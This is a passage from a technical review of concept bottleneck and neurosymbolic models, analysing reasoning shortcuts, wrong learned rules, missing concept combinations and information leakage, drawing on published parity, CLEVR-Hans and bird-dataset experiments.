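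The sum counts every pair of a concept map and a rule that fits the training labels. Subtracting $C$ removes the pairs with the intended semantics, which differ from the true concepts and rule only by a harmless reordering or renaming.

Shortcuts arise in a small version of the parity task with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, all nine pairs in the training data, no concept labels, and one extractor for both images. The extractor can't give 0 and 1 the same code, because 0 + 0 is even and 0 + 1 is odd. But it can give 0 and 2 the same code, since swapping one for the other never changes the parity of a sum. The digits 0 and 2 can share any of the three codes, and 1 can take either of the remaining two, which makes six such extractors.

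One code then goes unused. Five of the nine entries in the truth table involve that code, so they can take any values, which gives $2^5 = 32$ tables. The model can also swap the positions of the two digits without changing the sum. The total is 6 × 32 × 2 = 384 shortcuts, as Bortolotti and colleagues report.

The table below shows how their counts grow with the number of digit values. They used an approximate counting program for the hardest cases. The last column gives a direct calculation for a different situation, in which the concepts are correct but the training data contain no even digit followed by an odd one.

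| Digit values | Shortcuts when designers fix the rule | Joint shortcuts when the model learns the rule | Wrong rules that fit with correct concepts and missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 3 |
| 4 | 63 | 1.11 × 10⁵ | 15 |
| 5 | about 370 | 1.16 × 10⁸ | 63 |
| 6 | about 2,980 | 4.45 × 10¹¹ | 511 |
| 7 | about 25,600 | 8.08 × 10¹⁵ | 4,095 |
| 8 | about 262,000 | 5.39 × 10²⁰ | 65,535 |

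Bortolotti and colleagues say the digits run from 0 to N, but a recount by hand gives 384, 110,592 and 115,834,880 joint shortcuts when there are three, four and five possible digits, respectively. These counts match their entries for N = 3, 4 and 5, so N must be the number of possible digits, not the highest digit.

The largest numbers in the table overstate the variety of behaviour, because many of the joint shortcuts differ only in table entries that the model never uses. Counting those as the same shortcut reduces the total for three digit values from 384 to 12, and the total for eight from 5.39 × 10²⁰ to about 4.2 million. The reduced total for eight is still about 16 times as large as when designers fix the rule.

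For systems with explicit, fixed rules, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) proved in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting its shortcuts is #P-complete. No known method solves every large case of either problem quickly.

### When the data do determine the rule

If the count is zero, a model trained only on labels can recover both the concepts and the rule. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every concept bottleneck model that reaches maximum likelihood and satisfies a condition called extremality has the intended semantics. Their identifiability theorem assumes, as before, that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label.

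Extremality is needed because an extractor can output probabilities. Write $e_c$ for an output that puts all its probability on the combination $c$, and $f_y$ for the probability that the inference layer gives to label $y$. The condition is that, for any two combinations $c$ and $c'$ with different predicted labels, and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\max_y f_y\big(\lambda e_c + (1-\lambda)e_{c'}\big) \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y f_y(e_c),\ \max_y f_y(e_{c'})\Big).$$

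If the extractor divides its probability between two combinations that lead to different labels, the layer's confidence in its answer must be lower than it would be for at least one of those combinations alone.

The proof uses the fact that any uncertain concept map is a mixture of deterministic ones. If only the intended solution fits the labels, then a mixture of it with any other map includes one that mislabels some combination in the training data. An extractor can produce such a mixture by giving a definite answer for each image but using the wrong map for some images, in which case the model mislabels those images. It can also spread probability over several answers for a single image, in which case extremality keeps the probability of the correct label below 1. In both cases, the model does not reach maximum likelihood.

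Layers that average the rule's answers over the extractor's probabilities always satisfy extremality, but linear layers followed by the usual conversion to probabilities don't always. Linear layers of this kind also can't give any label a probability of exactly 1, so they can only approach the optimum. Bortolotti and colleagues show that such a layer satisfies the condition if its weights strongly favour one label for each combination of concept values. A model they trained to add two digits met the condition for 95% of the pairs of combinations with different labels and missed it by at most 0.0014 in the rest.

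Full concept supervision fixes $\alpha$ to the identity, so the only solutions left are the rules that agree with $\beta^*$ on the support. With $L$ labels and $m$ missing combinations, $L^m - 1$ of these rules are wrong. When $m = 0$, no wrong rules remain, so correct concepts and full support together fix the rule at the optimum, as long as the inference layer can express it. In the parity task, for example, exactly one table fits a model with perfect concepts and all 100 pairs in its training data.

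This also resolves an apparent conflict between two accounts of joint shortcuts. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) write that full concept supervision gives no guarantee about the inference layer, at least when concepts are spuriously correlated. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a later overview that shares several authors with that paper, also says that concept supervision doesn't necessarily recover the correct rule. The two can seem to conflict because the same passage in the overview says that concept-based models suffer from joint shortcuts "without the aid of concept supervision", which could suggest that concept labels eliminate them.

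The two accounts agree once support is considered. When the training data contains every combination, the joint shortcuts in the parity task all involve wrong concepts. For example, the 384 shortcuts for three digit values all merge 0 and 2, so full concept labels would remove them. When combinations are missing, concept labels still remove the shortcuts with wrong concepts, but not the wrong rules in the last column of the table. Labels for the missing combinations would remove these rules too, which is the idea behind knowledge supervision.

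### Do real datasets cover enough combinations?

These examples leave out combinations on purpose, but even a large real dataset is unlikely to contain nearly all the combinations that matter unless the concept list is very short. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. Even if every combination were equally common, a random sample of 1,048,576 images would miss about 37% of them.

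Real datasets usually have far fewer examples than there are possible combinations of concepts. The driving dataset that Bortolotti and colleagues used has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow 2,097,152 combinations, but fewer than 16,000 training frames. The frames cover less than 0.8% of the combinations, and probably far less, since ordinary traffic scenes repeat. Koh and colleagues' knee dataset has 36,369 data points and ten graded concepts. If each concept had just three grades, there would be 59,049 combinations.

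Most combinations of concepts may be impossible, such as a traffic light that is both red and green, and nobody needs a rule for those. But even if 99% of the combinations in the driving dataset were impossible, about 21,000 would remain, which is more than the number of training frames.

The combinations that do occur also vary widely in frequency. Suppose that a pedestrian in the road at a green light appears in one of every 10,000 frames. That combination belongs to the support, so with unlimited data the loss would determine how the model treats it. But a random sample of 16,000 frames has about a 20% chance of containing no such frames. A held-out test set from the same source is likely to contain few or none, so label accuracy may not reveal the problem.

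A better reply is that an inference layer doesn't have to be trained on every combination if it is simple enough. A linear score over 20 concepts has only 20 weights and a bias, so exact scores for 21 well-chosen combinations would fix the score for all the others. Labels are less informative than scores, but they still narrow down a linear layer much faster than they narrow down a truth table. But in the two-bit example, three labelled rows were enough to fix the linear layer's answer on the fourth, and that answer was wrong because the intended rule isn't linear.

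## Experiments that measure concepts and rules separately

Bortolotti and colleagues tested which of the many rules that fit the training labels a network learns. They trained models on the parity task using data in which no even digit was followed by an odd one, then scored the predicted labels and the learned rule separately.

### The parity experiment

The held-out pairs all have an even digit followed by an odd one, so the correct answer is always "odd". The dataset has 42,000 training pairs, 12,000 validation pairs and 6,000 test pairs.

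The inference layer has a weight for every pair of digit values, so it can represent the intended rule, unlike the linear layer in the two-bit example.

The researchers varied two kinds of supervision, providing each either in full or not at all. Concept labels train the extractor to recognize the digits in the images, and knowledge supervision trains the inference layer on the true digits paired with the right answer. When they used concept labels, they trained the model first on concepts alone, then on concepts and task labels together. They averaged the results over five random seeds and kept only the models with the best label F1 on validation data. To score the learned rule, they fed annotated digits straight into the inference layer and checked its answers.

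| Concept labels | Knowledge supervision | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, held-out pairs | Rule F1, familiar pairs | Rule F1, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.47 ± 0.07 |
| None | Full | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.06 | 0.58 ± 0.08 |
| Full | None | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.14 | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.31 ± 0.12 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.27 |

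With full concept labels and no knowledge supervision, the model labels familiar kinds of pairs almost perfectly but scores only 0.40 on the held-out ones. Its rule F1 falls from 0.88 to 0.31. The rule score is more informative because the inference layer received the true digits in that test, so misread digits can't explain the drop.

Knowledge supervision alone did not improve predictions of the held-out labels. The extractor could still assign its own codes to the digits, so what the layer had learned about the true digits was of little use. The rule F1 of 0.56 on familiar pairs is more surprising, because the layer had trained on those answers. A likely reason is that the scoring procedure first matches the true digits to the model's codes, and there is no good match when the model uses only two codes for ten digits.

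With both kinds of supervision, label F1 on the held-out pairs rose to 0.97. This suggests that the knowledge supervision covered the 25 missing pairs, since answers for the other 75 would only have repeated the training data. But rule F1 on the held-out pairs was only 0.69 and varied widely across the five runs, with a spread of 0.27. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that even this model lacks the intended semantics, but they don't explain why a layer that predicts labels so well has such an unreliable rule.

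### What the held-out scores can show

The results for this experiment don't include concept F1, but the supervised concepts were probably accurate. In the digit-addition task, a similar model reached a concept F1 of 0.99 with far fewer concept labels. The fully supervised parity model could hardly have labelled the held-out pairs so well if it often classified odd digits as even.

A more serious limitation is that every held-out pair has the same label. Let $r$ be the share of these pairs that a model labels "odd". None of its "odd" answers can be wrong, so its precision is 1, its recall is $r$, and the F1 score for "odd" is

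$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

A model that always answers "odd" gets an F1 of 1 without reading the digits, and a model that flips a coin gets about 0.67. A label F1 of 0.40 means that about 25% of the pairs were right, and a rule F1 of 0.31 means that about 18% were.

This calculation assumes that the published figures are F1 scores for "odd" alone. The paper describes its label scores as macro averages, meaning averages of the scores for "odd" and "even". But on this test set, such an average can't exceed 0.5 unless the model gets every pair right, which doesn't fit a result of 0.97 ± 0.02. If the figures are plain accuracies, the model got 40% of the labels right and its rule got 31%. Either way, the model with full concept labels did worse on the held-out pairs than random guessing would.

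Something therefore pushed its answers towards "even". Misread digits may be the cause, since, as shown earlier, they mostly push the missing entries of a truth table towards the wrong answer. Another possible cause is the balance of the labels. If the 75 familiar pairs are equally common, two thirds of the training labels are "even", and a layer that has learned nothing about a pair could default to the more common answer. An experiment that also held out some pairs with even sums could show whether the layer favours "even" in general or has learned a rule that is wrong about these particular pairs.

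The models with and without concept labels also seem to fail in different ways, although this is an interpretation. Without concept labels, a model can reduce each digit to "odd" or "even". One entry in its truth table then determines its output for all 25 held-out pairs, so it gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. A label F1 of 0.01 means that all five runs got essentially every pair wrong. If each run had filled that entry by a coin flip, all five would be wrong only once in 32 times. The result fits Bortolotti and colleagues' account, in which the biased data lead models to learn subtraction instead of the parity of the sum. A layer that can only output "odd" or "even" can't produce the −1 that subtraction would give, but its alternative, "even", is also wrong for these pairs.

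When the concepts are correct, each of the 25 pairs has its own entry in the learned table. A label F1 of 0.40 suggests that training filled these entries more or less arbitrarily, with a lean towards "even". Confirming this would require inspecting the learned tables.

### A wrong rule with no missing combinations

In the digit-addition task, the training data includes all 100 pairs of digits. The task has no joint reasoning shortcuts when the extractor reads the digits separately, so Bortolotti and colleagues used it to check their methods. Without concept labels, their concept bottleneck model recovered both the digits and the addition table almost perfectly, up to a renaming of the digits.

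The appendix also reports a version in which 20% of the digit pairs had concept labels. The rule score fell sharply, even though the labels should have made the task easier. The appendix includes versions of both models without a small entropy term that encourages a model to use all of its codes.

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Rule F1 | Rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
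| Concept labels for 20% of pairs | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| No concept labels, no entropy term | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Concept labels for 20% of pairs, no entropy term | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The second row is a particularly clear example of accurate concepts with a wrong rule. Missing combinations can't have caused the wrong rule, and the paper doesn't explain what did.

One possible explanation is that the inference layer depends on soft concept values. If the extractor had output the correct digits with certainty, the model's label accuracy would have been close to its rule accuracy of 59%, but it was 98%. An extractor is scored as correct on a 3 whenever it gives "3" the highest probability, even if it also gives some probability to other digits. The layer could learn to use those other probabilities, which is a form of leakage, and then make errors when it receives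 a definite 3. Another possible explanation is that the scoring procedure matches codes to digits incorrectly.

If the first reading is right, having a human replace both predicted digits with the true ones on every test input would lower this model's accuracy from 98% to roughly 59%, even though the predicted digits were nearly always correct.

The identifiability theorem applies only to models that reach the best possible likelihood, so this result doesn't contradict it. The version with concept labels for 20% of the pairs had a negative log-likelihood of 0.70, further from the optimum than the 0.11 of the version with no concept labels. A model can therefore give the right label almost every time and still be too far from the optimum for the theorem to apply.

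The parity experiment has a similar pattern. With full concept labels and no knowledge supervision, label F1 on familiar pairs was 0.97 but rule F1 was 0.88. With both kinds of supervision, held-out label F1 was 0.97 and held-out rule F1 was 0.69. In both cases the model did better on images than its inference layer did on the true digits.

### Why the other runs don't isolate the rule

The paper's main results on three other tasks come from models trained without concept labels. The first is parity with all 100 pairs in the training data. In the second, Clevr, the model sorts images of two to four simple objects into three classes. The third, BDD-OIA, is the driving dataset with 21 concepts and four possible actions as labels. The table gives the results for the concept bottleneck model.

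| Task | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, all pairs | 0.90 ± 0.18 | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 |
| Clevr | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.06 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.03 |

These models have poor concepts as well as poor rule scores, and the poor concepts make the rule scores hard to interpret. Suppose a parity model uses code 0 for even digits and code 1 for odd ones, and its truth table gives the right answer for every combination of these two codes. The rule test also feeds in the other eight codes, which the extractor never outputs, so training has not corrected their entries. The rule score ends up near chance even though the table is right for every input it receives in practice.

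The driving models also don't fit the labels well. DeepProbLog, which received the correct traffic rules in advance, reached a label F1 of only 0.69 and a concept F1 of 0.44 on the same data. The concepts were evidently difficult to recognise even when there was no rule to learn.

Bortolotti and colleagues also increased supervision step by step. On the parity task with all pairs present, more concept labels improved both the concept and the rule scores, as expected from the argument about missing combinations. Knowledge supervision helped little, probably because a model with the correct rule can still learn the wrong digits.

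On Clevr, the researchers could supervise the rule for at most 500 of the more than 85 million possible combinations. The learned rule didn't generalise to another random sample of 100 combinations. But with so few supervised combinations, this result doesn't rule out success with a better choice of them.

### Simplicity bias

Bortolotti and colleagues attribute many of these failures to simplicity bias, which can affect the concepts as well as the rule. In the parity task, the intended solution distinguishes ten digits and needs a table of 100 entries. A solution that distinguishes only odd from even fits the same labels with two codes and four entries.

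Their main evidence comes from concept collapse, the share of the available codes that a model never uses. A model that uses two codes for ten digits has a collapse of 0.80. The table below compares two tasks that use the same kind of images. Deep Symbolic Learning, by Daniele and colleagues, is the system that learns a truth table.

| Model | Collapse on addition | Collapse on parity |
|---|---|---|
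| Concept bottleneck model | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| DeepProbLog, with the correct rule given | 0.01 | 0.36 |

A model must tell all ten digits apart to add two of them, but not to find the parity of their sum. The models kept the distinctions that the labels required and dropped many of the others. In one published example, a parity model had reduced the digits to two codes, with a table of 0s and 1s for their four combinations. DeepProbLog also merged digits, so the tendency doesn't depend on the model having to learn its own rule.

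Some models showed little collapse. A self-explaining neural network, which computes a new set of concept weights for each input, had a collapse of 0.01 on parity, although its concept F1 was still only 0.49. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that its more flexible inference layer explains the low collapse. The concept bottleneck model for the driving scenes had a collapse of 0.06. They suspect that this model fit the data too poorly for the effect to appear, and that a penalty favouring fewer weights would increase the collapse, but they didn't test this.

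Preventing collapse isn't enough to produce the right concepts or the right rule. Contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, stopped the parity models from merging digits, but the models' concept and rule scores didn't improve.

The evidence is weaker for models with full concept labels. Collapse happens in the extractor, and accurate concept labels prevent it, so the collapse scores can't show whether the inference layer is also biased toward simple rules. The rule F1 of 0.31 on held-out parity pairs is consistent with such a bias. The rule "odd only if the first digit is odd and the second is even" gets every held-out pair wrong, and it is arguably simpler than the intended rule, which requires comparing the two digits. But a layer that defaults to the more common label would also score badly.

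Abbe and colleagues' results on low-degree functions give an independent reason to expect a bias towards simple rules. The results don't apply directly here, because the networks they cover receive bits, while this inference layer receives one of ten values for each digit and has a separate weight for every pair.

### The grey cube in CLEVR-Hans

An earlier experiment provides evidence that a model learned a wrong rule after its extractor had learned the concepts from labelled scenes. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) built CLEVR-Hans, a dataset in which some classes have a misleading feature during training.

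The smaller version has three classes, each with 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. Images in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but its colour is random in the test images. Images in the second class contain a small metal cube and a small sphere. The sphere is always metal in the training and validation images, but not always in the test images. Images in the third class contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no misleading feature. The intended rule for the first class therefore covers images with a non-grey large cube and a large cylinder, but the training data contain no such images.

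The concept extractor lists the objects in a scene with their shape, size, colour, material and position. Stammer and colleagues rounded its outputs for shape, size and colour to definite values, which limits how much the next component can exploit soft values for those attributes. That component was a transformer that takes a set of objects as input, so it is much harder to interpret than a table of weights. They compared the whole system with an ordinary image classifier and averaged the results over five seeds.

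| Model | Classes | Accuracy with misleading features | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based | 3 | 98.55% | 81.71% |
| Ordinary classifier | 3 | 99.55% | 70.34% |
| Concept-based | 7 | 96.88% | 90.97% |
| Ordinary classifier | 7 | 96.09% | 84.50% |

On the first class alone, the concept-based model's test accuracy was only 52.98%. The dataset uses eight colours, so a model that required a grey cube would classify about one in eight of these images correctly. The actual score suggests that the model used grey as strong evidence for the class but did not always require it.

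Label accuracy on the validation images did not reveal the problem, because those images had the same grey cubes. Stammer and colleagues revealed it with integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input to a component contributed to its output. The inputs here were named attributes of objects, so the explanation could show that the colour grey had counted towards the first class.

A heat map over the pixels could not have shown whether the model was using the cube's shape or its colour, because the map would be the same either way. The cube and the cylinder are the right objects for the model to focus on, but that doesn't mean it uses the right properties. When the researchers trained the ordinary classifier to focus on the right objects, its heat maps improved, but its test accuracy rose only from 70.34% to 70.77%.

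The experiment doesn't completely isolate the rule, because Stammer and colleagues assumed that the extractor was nearly perfect. After they corrected the concept-based model with simulated human feedback, its accuracy on the test images was 91.31% with predicted concepts and nearly 100% with the true ones. Misread objects may therefore also account for some of the original errors. But the explanations and the size of the gap on the first class both suggest that the reasoning component was the main cause, and Stammer and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

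The version with seven classes supports the link between missing combinations and wrong rules. Four of its classes have misleading features, but the models did better on the classes that the two versions share. Stammer and colleagues suggest that this is because the seven-class version has more images of other classes that contain large grey cubes. Grey is therefore a less reliable sign of the first class during training, so a model gains less by using it.

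### Few studies score the learned rule

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 score the rule learned by a model trained with full concept labels. The biased parity experiment appears to be the only one that scores the rule on concept combinations missing from training. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* draws on Bortolotti and colleagues' results for its warning about concept supervision, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

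*What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) examines certificates based on a model's predicted concepts. On unseen combinations, models with supervised concepts misread some concepts, and the misread concepts can still satisfy the stated relations between them. In one method, which computes each concept from a selected region of the image, 13.8% of the certificates on unseen combinations were wrong. A drop in label accuracy on unseen combinations therefore does not by itself show that a model has learned the wrong rule, because the model may have misread the concepts instead.

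Rule scores are scarce partly because most datasets come without a rule to compare against. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the bird photographs, for which nobody has written down the intended rule. Their own synthetic benchmarks do have a known rule. In one, the model sorts 7,680 fictional robots into two types according to their body parts. Researchers can choose which parts matter and leave a type of foot out of the training data. They can also replace the images with tables of true concept values, so that label accuracy measures only the learned rule.

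Skirzyński and colleagues propose measuring how much accuracy a model gains over an ordinary model after human corrections, and how much work it saves. Neither measure compares the learned rule with the known one, and the difference can matter. In their second benchmark, a model checks whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts that say whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. They make some invalid boards by swapping two numbers within a column of a valid board. The column still contains every digit, but two rows now each contain a duplicate. If all the invalid boards were made this way, a rule that checked only the nine rows would label every board correctly while ignoring the other 18 concepts.

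## What concept accuracy misses about the concept values

A model can also learn a wrong rule when its training data contains every combination of concepts. Most inference layers receive soft concept values, such as 0.51 or 0.99, instead of just 0 or 1. Concept accuracy rounds these values before comparing them with the annotations, so 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "present", but the inference layer can respond differently to each.

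### How soft values can carry the label

In the two-bit task, the label is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. Suppose all four combinations occur in training and the inference layer predicts 1 when the two concept values sum to more than 1.25.

| True bits | Extractor's output | Sum | Prediction from the output | Prediction from the true bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 (correct) | 0 (correct) |
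| 1, 1 | 0.51, 0.51 | 1.02 | 0 (correct) | 1 (incorrect) |
| 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.49 | 1.48 | 1 (correct) | 0 (incorrect) |
| 0, 1 | 0.49, 0.99 | 1.48 | 1 (correct) | 0 (incorrect) |

Every predicted concept value rounds to the true bit, so concept accuracy is 100%, and label accuracy is also 100%. But when the concept values are exactly 0 or 1, the learned rule gives the right label for only one combination in four. If a person replaced every predicted value with the true bit, label accuracy would therefore fall to 25%.

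With definite inputs, the designers could tell from low training accuracy that a linear layer was too simple for this task. Here the extractor compensates for the layer by shifting the concept values, so training accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

Joint training can favour this arrangement. If the four rows are equally common and the concepts are definite, a linear layer cannot reduce the label loss below about 0.69 per example. The soft values let the label loss approach zero but raise the concept loss to about 0.68. Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss a weight of 0.01 for birds, and at that weight it adds only 0.007 to the total loss.

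The extra information in these soft values is an example of leakage.

### The first findings

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage in models that grade arthritis from knee x-rays. The researchers jointly trained each model with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared it with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The predictor's typical error in the grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The value each model predicted for its single concept must therefore have carried information about the grade that the true value does not contain.

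Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that training does not reward leakage when the extractor is trained before the inference layer. Their sequential models did perform much more like the predictor given true concept values, although they had slightly lower errors than that predictor for nine of the ten concepts.

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influenced an output, to check what the bird models' concepts were based on. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird, even in a model trained independently. For "leg colour", all three mapping methods failed to highlight the leg. They cautioned that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models, so the maps are only suggestive evidence.

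Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and their true values were useless for the task. They trained the extractor, froze it, and then trained an inference network on its outputs. The network classified 69% of test images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

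In their explanation, the probability an extractor gives to a concept depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so two images on the same side of the boundary can get different values. In this experiment, the values for "is a 4" largely preserved the order of the images along their main direction of variation. That direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

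In another of their experiments, an inference network reached 74.5% label accuracy with the true concepts and 95.9% with the predicted ones, even though the extractor picked the right concept only 87% of the time. Changing the extractor's output function lowered label accuracy with the predicted concepts from 95.9% to 89.5%. Label accuracy therefore depends partly on how engineers build the extractor, so a high score is weak evidence that the named concepts are relevant to the task.

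### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted value, $c_i$ the true one, $y$ the label and $H(y)$ the total uncertainty about the label. The score is zero if the predicted value is no more informative about the label than the true concept is. In the two-bit example, a true bit on its own gives no information about the label, but each of its four possible soft values occurs with only one label. Both concepts therefore have the maximum score of 1. A companion score, for interconcept leakage, measures how much more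 informative predicted concepts are about each other than the true concepts are.

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost identical concept and label accuracy. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values and measured how far each model's label accuracy fell below that of an inference layer trained on true concepts.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
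|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table of numbers | Less leaky | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Synthetic table of numbers | More leaky | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Simple 2D shapes | Less leaky | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Simple 2D shapes | More leaky | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Rendered 3D shapes | Less leaky | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Rendered 3D shapes | More leaky | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

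A layer trained on the true concepts of the 3D shapes reached 100% accuracy, but the leakier model was right only about 33% of the time when given true concepts, even though concept accuracy showed no errors in its extractor. The two 3D-shape models differed only in the weight on the concept loss (0.1 versus 0.01).

Across eight datasets, the correlation between the concepts-task score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The score is useful but incomplete, partly because it examines concepts one at a time and would miss information about the label that appears only in combinations of concept values.

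Parisini and colleagues also tested what causes leakage. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear inference layer for a nonlinear task, as in the two-bit example, increased it in seven of nine. Putting more weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the loss function. The concept loss requires each concept unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't penalise the unit for containing other information. In principle, one unit could encode the whole image and still meet this requirement.

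One experiment used two sets of images with known properties, MPI3D and Shapes3D. The models had to predict an object's shape from concepts only weakly related to it. Every model predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. The standard concept bottleneck model also got nearly 100% of the labels right, while two variants that pass only yes-or-no values to the inference layer got about 24% right on one dataset and 30% on the other. At least 70 percentage points of the standard model's label accuracy therefore came from information outside the named concepts.

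The standard model's units also retained information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, knowing the units' values removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about orientation, which was neither a concept nor related to the label. This supports Mahinpei and colleagues' view that leakage can occur even when training does not reward it.

Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls each unit towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when it is absent. At its strongest, the penalty reduced their measure of leakage to zero on both datasets, but label accuracy fell to 25% on one and 30% on the other. On ordinary photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the measure fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

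### Accurate concepts based on the wrong evidence

A concept value can also be misleading when it is correct and definite, for example when a model infers "red wing" from the shape of the beak. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023) reports that when two concepts are highly correlated, a model may learn only one and use it to predict the other. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* found that many models in practical use changed their concept predictions in response to irrelevant parts of the input.

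In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) examine how a network arranges the evidence for its concepts internally. They sort the network's filters, which detect visual patterns, into groups whose members respond alike. Group coherence measures whether the filters in a group all relate mainly to the same concept. Concept coverage measures how many of a concept's relevant filters fall in a single group. The integrity score is the square root of the product of these two measures.

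On the bird photographs, a standard model had a concept accuracy of 90.8% and an integrity score of 0.50. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, had a concept accuracy of 91.5% but an integrity score of 0.36. When Huang and colleagues trained a standard model with a penalty that encourages well-separated groups, the integrity score rose to 0.62 and concept accuracy stayed almost the same.

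They also masked the background of the photographs, which reduced the standard model's concept accuracy from 90.8% to 85.3% and its species accuracy from 65.3% to 36.0%. Leakage could explain the larger fall in species accuracy, but so could the concept errors. With 112 concepts, a fall of 5.5 points means about six more wrong concepts per photo, which could be enough to change the predicted species. The model with the penalty lost slightly less accuracy on both measures.

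These results come from single training runs, and the integrity score depends heavily on how many groups the researchers choose. Huang and colleagues also note that a high score doesn't guarantee a concept is based on the right evidence. For example, a tidy group of filters for "red wing" could still respond to the beak.

### The audit of the bird dataset

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published a detailed audit of the sources of concept bottleneck models' accuracy on the bird photographs. The dataset has two versions of its concept labels. In the original, one crowd worker recorded which attributes were present in each photo. Most studies instead use Koh and colleagues' labels, which are set for each species by majority vote.

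Saralajew and colleagues began their audit by measuring how well the true concepts predict the species. They trained a linear classifier, a small neural network and a set of decision trees on the original per-photo labels for the usual 112 concepts. The best of these models identified 37.5% of the test birds correctly. Concept bottleneck models usually score above 70%.

In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, an inference layer trained on the bird concepts reached 100%, which seems to contradict this result. The difference probably comes from the choice of labels. With per-species labels, a classifier can treat the list of concepts as a code for the species and look up the answer, whereas per-photo labels give it only what a person recorded about that bird.

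The crowd workers' labels and the per-species labels agree on about 82% of photo-concept pairs, so a model that predicted exactly what the workers saw would have a concept accuracy of about 82% against the per-species labels. The audited models scored about 95%. To score that high, a model has to predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photo, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden. Very high concept accuracy on this benchmark is therefore a sign that the model recognises the species first and infers attributes from it.

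Saralajew and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the species from each model's concept values alone, both before and after rounding.

| Model | Concept labels | Concept accuracy | Model's own species accuracy | Species accuracy from soft values | Species accuracy from rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Per species | 94.8% | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
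| Concept embedding model | Per species | 94.9% | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck model | Per photo | 80.2% | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | Per photo | 79.8% | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With per-species labels, rounding makes almost no difference, so the extra information must be in the pattern of yes-or-no answers. With per-photo labels, rounding lowers accuracy by about five points for the bottleneck model and more than 13 for the embedding model. The embedding model's own accuracy is also well above what its soft concept values support, because its inference layer uses the vectors behind them.

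### Could something else explain the gap?

Improper information may not explain the whole gap between 37% and 70%. A weak classifier is an unlikely explanation, since three kinds of classifier gave similar results. Noisy annotations are a more plausible one. Keeping only the annotations that workers had marked as certain lowered accuracy instead of raising it, but this also discarded almost half the annotations, so the test doesn't rule out noise.

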